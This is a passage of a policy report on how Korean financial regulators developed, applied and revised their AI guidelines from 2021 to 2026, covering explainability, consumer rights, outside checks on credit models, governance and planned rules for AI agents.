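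A surrogate is only helpful if it behaves like the model it is supposed to explain. In its 2022 plan, the FSC raised the idea of setting a minimum level of agreement between the two, for example 90% of predictions. That figure could be misleading if a bank applied it to all applicants together. If the original model refuses 10% of applicants, a surrogate that approved everyone would agree with it 90% of the time but could not explain any refusals. It would be better to measure agreement separately among refused applicants.

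Two models can reach the same decision for different reasons, so even a high level of agreement between them would not prove that the explanation was right. The plan cited draft principles from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, including one that an explanation should properly reflect the process behind the result. The FSC intended to commission research on these questions and planned a guide to explainable AI for the first quarter of 2023, with definitions, requirements and examples from credit scoring.

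### Notice and the right to challenge a result

Clause 6 said that firms must tell customers when AI was in use, what rights the law gave them, and how to object or complain. The FSC's paper specified that firms should tell customers about the AI in advance. The 2022 guide gave the example of a bank whose loan product page stated that AI would screen applications.

The main legal right behind this notice came from Article 36-2 of the Credit Information Act, which was binding whether or not a firm followed the guidelines. As the FSC summarised it in the 2021 paper and the 2022 guide, the article covered automated evaluations of individuals by credit bureaus and financial companies. It let a person:

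- ask whether the evaluation was automated, and request an explanation of the result, the main criteria and the underlying data
- submit information that they thought would improve the result
- object, by asking the company to correct or delete underlying data and recalculate the result

Under the Act, people could ask whether a machine had assessed them, but they might never think to. The guidelines added a duty to give advance notice, which applied to customer-facing AI in general, including chatbots and fraud detection, where the 2022 guide found no legal duty to explain the AI's results to customers. There, customers had to rely largely on the firm's own complaints process, such as a transfer from a chatbot to a human agent. The explainability clauses also supported the legal right to an explanation, since a bank cannot explain a result properly if it cannot get usable reasons from its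 model.

The FSC said that the right to object led to a recalculation, but did not mention a fresh decision by a person. A recalculation helps if a credit record wrongly shows a repaid loan as unpaid. It helps less when the data are correct but the model treats the person unfairly, because the same model will normally give the same answer to the same data.

장 doubted that ordinary people could use such rights effectively. Lenders treat their scoring methods as trade secrets, so customers may not know what to challenge. Between 2020 and 2022, people with thin credit histories made 82 objections to a credit bureau (장 named it as NICE in one place and KCB in another), and it accepted none of them. But 28 of the objections questioned the reasons for a grade and 20 asked how to raise it. The bureau could answer many of these without changing a score, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. The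 small number of objections is perhaps more worrying, because the group included about 12 million people.

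## How the guidelines were received, applied and replaced

Two assessments of the guidelines appeared on 12 October 2021, three months after the FSC published them. Writing for the National Assembly Research Service, 이 and 박 welcomed the direction the guidelines set for consumer protection but objected to their vague wording. They proposed a self-checklist that would build on existing statutes, such as the Financial Consumer Protection Act, and explain its terms in a glossary. One of their models was the European Commission's 2020 assessment list for trustworthy AI, which included a question on whether an independent third party could audit the system. The FSC took up that problem the following year.

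The Korea Development Bank's research institute accepted that firms would decide for themselves whether to apply the guidelines. It expected AI to spread quickly through credit scoring and loan screening, and advised firms to guard against discrimination and keep improving their data.

Both institutions were public bodies, so their comments don't reliably show what banks or consumer groups thought. The FSC's August 2022 plan better reflects the views of people working in finance, who had asked for a separate guide to consult when introducing each type of service. The FSC acknowledged that smaller firms in particular lacked advice on what to check.

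이 and 박 had found no detailed rules by 5 October 2021. The authorities published the detailed rules on 4 August 2022, ten months late, after spending about a year collecting comments from financial firms. A bank that waited for these rules before changing its systems therefore could not have met the original target of full use by the end of 2021.

### The 2022 guide

The FSC, the FSS and the industry associations formed a working group for the guide in January 2022. They surveyed the AI that firms were using and picked the five most common services: credit scoring and loan screening, fraud detection, chatbots, product recommendations and robo-advisers. From April, a different association led the drafting for each service. For example, the Korea Federation of Banks led on lending and the life insurers' association led on chatbots. This made the guide more practical, but it also gave the industry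 a role in writing the questions that its own firms would have to answer.

The guide applied the clauses on scope, governance and outsourcing to every firm, and adapted the four life-cycle stages to each service. Firms answered its questions by ticking "yes" or "no", with "not applicable" as a further option for many of them. One item on risk management looked like this:

| Part of the item | Content |
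|---|---|
| Principle | The firm must have a policy for managing the potential risks of AI |
| Question | Has the firm set criteria for rating a system's level of risk, taking account of its influence on consumers? Yes / No |
| What to confirm | The criteria separate the levels of risk clearly |
| Example | A sample bank rates its lending AI as high-risk only when it entirely replaces human decisions |

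A bank that copied the example could truthfully tick "yes" because its criteria would exist and be clear, even if they didn't identify the systems most likely to harm customers. Some other questions were harder to satisfy with paperwork. For instance, where AI replaced a human decision, the firm had to confirm that managers and users could interpret and trace how the system had reached its decision.

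The guide also described a sample card company that reviewed all its AI systems and concluded that the guide applied to only one, a credit model for sole proprietors. A company that narrowed the scope this way could complete the whole checklist without examining its chatbot.

The guide contained the concrete questions that 이 and 박 had wanted. But its common sections used the same boxes for duties and recommendations, so a compliance officer still had to work out which "no" answers meant a breach of the law.

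The best evidence on adoption is discouraging. Most firms in the FSS's 2025 survey still had no ethics principles for AI, the subject of the guide's first governance question. The largest companies seem to have moved further since then. 예 (2026), in *금융지주가 'AI 컨트롤타워'… 자금세탁 방지·투자정보 적용 [금융권 AX 대전환]*, reported that the holding companies of the five biggest financial groups now set AI strategy and risk standards, which their banks and other subsidiaries then applied.

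### Outside checks on credit models and security

Under both the guidelines and the guide, firms largely assessed themselves. In its August 2022 plan, the FSC conceded that the means for a third party to verify a firm's AI objectively were "somewhat lacking". It considered outside verification necessary where AI seriously affected consumers, as in credit scoring.

The FSC introduced checks on credit bureaus' AI models in April 2023. They built on an existing system, in which a committee had examined the bureaus' traditional models since 2020 under the Credit Information Act. The head of the Korea Credit Information Services chaired the committee, whose experts came from research, finance, law and consumer protection. The FSC's *｢AI 신용평가모형 검증체계｣ 및 ｢AI 보안 가이드라인｣ 주요내용* (2023) listed four areas in which the new checks differed from the old ones:

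- Data: whether the bureau takes non-financial data from reliable sources and tests their accuracy. For example, it might recheck a shop's sales figures if they change by more than 10% in a month.
- Choice of model: why the bureau chose its algorithm and variables.
- Explanation: whether the bureau can explain its model and scores to consumers.
- Performance: whether the model separates good borrowers from bad ones and remains stable. The committee also looks for overfitting, which means that a model has learned its training data so closely that it predicts new cases badly.

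These checks were an advance on self-assessment, but their scope was narrow. The committee was to start with bureaus that scored sole proprietors and move on to those that scored individuals later. The checks did not cover banks' own models, and the FSC had suggested in 2022 that it might extend the checks only to banks that applied for them. A small bank using a vendor's lending model, as in the earlier example, would have had no outside check. None of the four additions required a bureau to compare results across groups, so a bureau could satisfy them without running the fairness tests described in the 2021 guidelines.

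The FSC published the security guideline on the same day, a few months later than planned. It was more specific than the 2021 clause on building the "best" security system. Developers were to record where their training data came from, attack their own models before launch to test their defences, and limit how often users could query a model, because attackers can work out how it behaves from its answers. The FSC's example was limiting a chatbot to fewer than ten replies a minute. One item on a separate checklist for chatbots was whether a firm warned users not to enter personal information the chatbot did not need.

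In August 2026 the Financial Security Institute, which supports the industry on security, announced a broader system of outside testing. Its ten criteria covered bias, security threats and hallucinations (false statements that an AI system presents as fact). According to The Asia Business Daily's *Financial Security Institute Develops Financial AI Safety Evaluation System* (2026), the institute planned to try the system out with financial firms in late 2026 and start formal evaluations in 2027.

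### Why the FSC rewrote the guidelines

The technology had changed a great deal since 2021. In its 2022 plan, the FSC described financial firms whose staff wrote a chatbot's expected questions and answers one by one. A bank could read all those answers before launch. Generative AI composes new answers, so a bank can test only a sample of them in advance. AI agents add a further risk because they can act on a customer's behalf, for instance by moving money.

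At a March 2025 seminar on generative AI, Noh Seong-ho of the Korea Capital Market Institute called for more specific and timely rules. He thought Korea's financial AI guidelines were consistent with those of major foreign countries in emphasizing stability, but said they relied on the technology known when the authorities wrote them and overlapped with existing supervisory rules, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Capital Research Institute*. He also said that abstract principles took firms a long time to interpret and could hold back new services.

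Noh also complained that most of the guidelines did not make clear what counted as a violation or what sanction would follow. In Noh's view, they gave too little guidance on what a firm should do after launching a service that broke them, such as withdrawing it and compensating customers. The 2021 text covered compensation where a firm used a contractor, but it had no general procedure for withdrawing a harmful system.

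By December 2025 the FSC was merging the 2021 guidelines and the 2023 security guideline into one text. The AI Basic Act, due to take effect in 2026, gave the FSC another reason to revise them. The Asia Business Daily's *Growing AI Governance Burden for Financial Sector* reported that the Act's enforcement decree would place new legal obligations, including risk management measures, on banks that used AI for loan screening. KB Kookmin, Hana and NH Nonghyup planned to revise their internal systems to fit both the Act and the new guidelines.

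Loan screening is therefore the financial use on which the Act most clearly places binding duties. The Act does not make the rest of the guidelines binding, and a system does not become "high-impact" just because a bank runs it. But the FSC refers to high-impact AI "or others" regulated under the Act, so firms also need to check their other systems against it. The law firm Shin & Kim (법무법인 세종) told clients in its *세종 Financial Regulation Review* (2026) that non-financial firms need to do the same.

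### The seven principles of 2026

The FSC announced the new guidelines on 18 June 2026, four days before they took effect. Its English summary set out seven principles:

- Governance: the chief executive and other executives pay close attention to AI, and the firm assigns specific roles and responsibilities.
- Legitimacy: the firm complies with both financial and AI law.
- Means of assistance: at the current stage, AI assists people, who supervise it and remain responsible for decisions.
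- Credibility: the data and models are reliable.
- Financial stability: the firm minimises risks to the financial system at every stage, including design and training.
- Good faith: the firm puts consumers' interests first.
- Security: the firm sets security standards and keeps checking and improving them.

Fairness and explanation, both prominent in the 2021 guidelines, are not separate principles, although firms could treat them as part of credibility or good faith.

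The change in executive responsibility is substantial. The 2021 guidelines asked for an approval officer for high-risk services but did not single out the chief executive. Kang Hyun-jung, a lawyer at Kim & Chang, explained the new arrangements at a forum that Herald Business covered in June 2026. An internal decision-making body would approve high-risk and high-impact services, draw up risk policies and report to the board, while a separate risk management unit would monitor compliance. This gives senior managers less room to leave AI to the technology department, but collective decisions can also make it harder to tell which executive is responsible.

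The 2026 guidelines are also stricter about AI's role in decisions. In 2021 a bank could let AI replace human decisions under its supervision, but the new text treats AI as an aid. The FSC's English summary places ultimate responsibility on "the AI supervisor", an unclear phrase, but The Asia Business Daily's *Government to Fully Support AX in Finance* (2026) reported that final decisions and responsibility must stay with employees and executives. A bank whose model refuses loans without any human decision would seem to depart from this principle, though the wording would still allow a loan officer to confirm the model's refusals routinely with a click.

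The principle on financial stability is new and, on paper, fills the gap that the 2021 text left on herding, which occurs when firms with similar algorithms act alike. A single firm will find it hard to apply, however, because it can test its own trading model but cannot see whether its competitors' models would sell the same shares on the same day. Only a supervisor with information from many firms could judge that.

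The duty of good faith goes further than the 2021 consumer rights, which mostly concerned notice, explanation and redress. For example, a bank's recommendation model might rank funds partly by the commission the bank earns. The bank could tell customers about the AI and how to complain while still steering them towards expensive products. The 2026 principle would also require it to consider whether the ranking served the customer.

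The legal force of the guidelines hardly changed. They are still self-regulatory, and each firm decides how far to apply them based on its staff, resources, use of AI and level of risk. They also remain ambiguous. Shin & Kim described the text as self-regulation that every financial firm using AI should observe, but also told clients that each firm could set its own level of application. Libatique's *FSC sets human accountability standards for financial sector AI* (2026) reported that the authorities were considering binding rules.

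According to 류, the 2026 guidelines apply to any financial firm that adopts AI, whatever its sector or the task, so they seem to have dropped the 2021 exclusion of systems that did not affect customers. Firms also got more help from the start than in 2021. The FSS's risk management framework and a security guidebook accompanied the new guidelines, and the FSC arranged a help desk.

### Reactions to the new guidelines

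At the June forum, Chae Sang-mi, who presented the survey on firms' dependence on vendors, argued that supervision should move from prior approval to continuous verification. This would suit systems that change after launch better than a form completed once. She wanted firms to register their uses of AI, update their assessments of each one's importance, and show evidence that their models were operating safely. When a firm changed a model significantly, what it had to report, check and tell consumers would depend on the risk.

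In August, Seo Jeong-ho of the Korea Institute of Finance warned against too much control. He said complicated risk assessments and paperwork could delay new services, and firms might satisfy the supervisor's checklist without managing the risk. Staff might also turn to unapproved outside AI tools, which could leak customer data. He argued that the authorities should not sanction a firm merely for departing from the guidelines.

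His argument follows from the guidelines being voluntary. Penalizing firms for ignoring them would make them mandatory, and a firm may have a safer method of its own. But his argument does not address Noh's complaint that customers lack protection when a service goes wrong. The two positions are compatible if the authorities punish breaches of law and the law covers the harm that AI can do.

Seo wanted specific minimum requirements for explainability and transparency. He also wanted firms' accountability charts, which set out each executive's duties for internal control, to name the person ultimately responsible for each stage of an AI system's life. His colleague Seo Byung-ho had made a similar proposal in December 2025.

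In August 2026 the newspaper Seoul Shinmun reported that banks were expanding their use of AI assistants but feared being held liable if one recommended an unsuitable product or quoted the wrong loan limit. The authorities stressed that the legal duty to explain products still applied, and banks were trying to decide how much to leave to the AI.

On 5 December, Yeon Tae-hoon, also of the Korea Institute of Finance, warned that firms could read the new governance arrangements in the guidelines as giving the AI ethics committee power over business decisions as well as ethical ones, and that many might simply copy the structure. He proposed that the committee give independent advice, while another body approved projects and managed their risks. The people promoting an AI system and those controlling its risks would report separately to the board. This separation helps because a committee that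 approves a profitable lending model may be reluctant to find fault with it later.

Yeon did not want one structure for every firm. He noted that DBS in Singapore divides the work between a technology committee and a risk committee of its board, while JPMorgan uses its existing risk and audit committees. A small Korean lender could likewise use the risk committee it already has.

### Rules for AI agents

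On 1 December 2026 the FSC announced a plan that went well beyond the guidelines. Existing laws on electronic transactions and consumer protection are based on the assumption that a person recommends a product or carries out a transaction. The FSC intends to write conduct rules for AI services that apply the statutory principles for selling financial products, and to decide what an AI agent may do and who is responsible when something goes wrong. It also plans common standards for an agent's identity, the authority a customer has given it, and the record of its transactions.

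The plan includes a new type of licensed business for companies that instruct payments or transfers without holding the money. For supervision, the FSC proposed safety evaluations of AI models, continuous monitoring, procedures for handling incidents, and measures against herding, a risk that no single firm can assess alone. It also plans to loosen some restrictions. Financial companies with strong security would no longer have to keep their internal networks separate from the internet, and companies could share some customer data with affiliates and partners.

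The trials will start with a fairly safe task, transfers between a customer's own accounts. Agents will begin making these transfers in January 2027, and the authorities will widen the trials depending on the results, according to 김 (2026), in *'AI가 대신 이체' 내년 1월 실증…금융위, '지급지시업' 신설 추진*. The financial newspaper Edaily described a customer who asks whether she has enough money for this month's card bill. The agent compares her balance with the amount due, proposes a transfer from another account and makes it once she approves.

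In that example the customer makes the final decision, whereas the June guidelines assign final decisions to a firm's employees and executives. Her approval also protects her only if she understands the proposal. A transfer between her own accounts is easy enough to understand, but a loan or an investment recommended by an agent is harder. A public-private task force under the FSC's vice chairman began work on the detailed rules in December, with separate groups for conduct standards, risk management, security, the trials and changes to the law.
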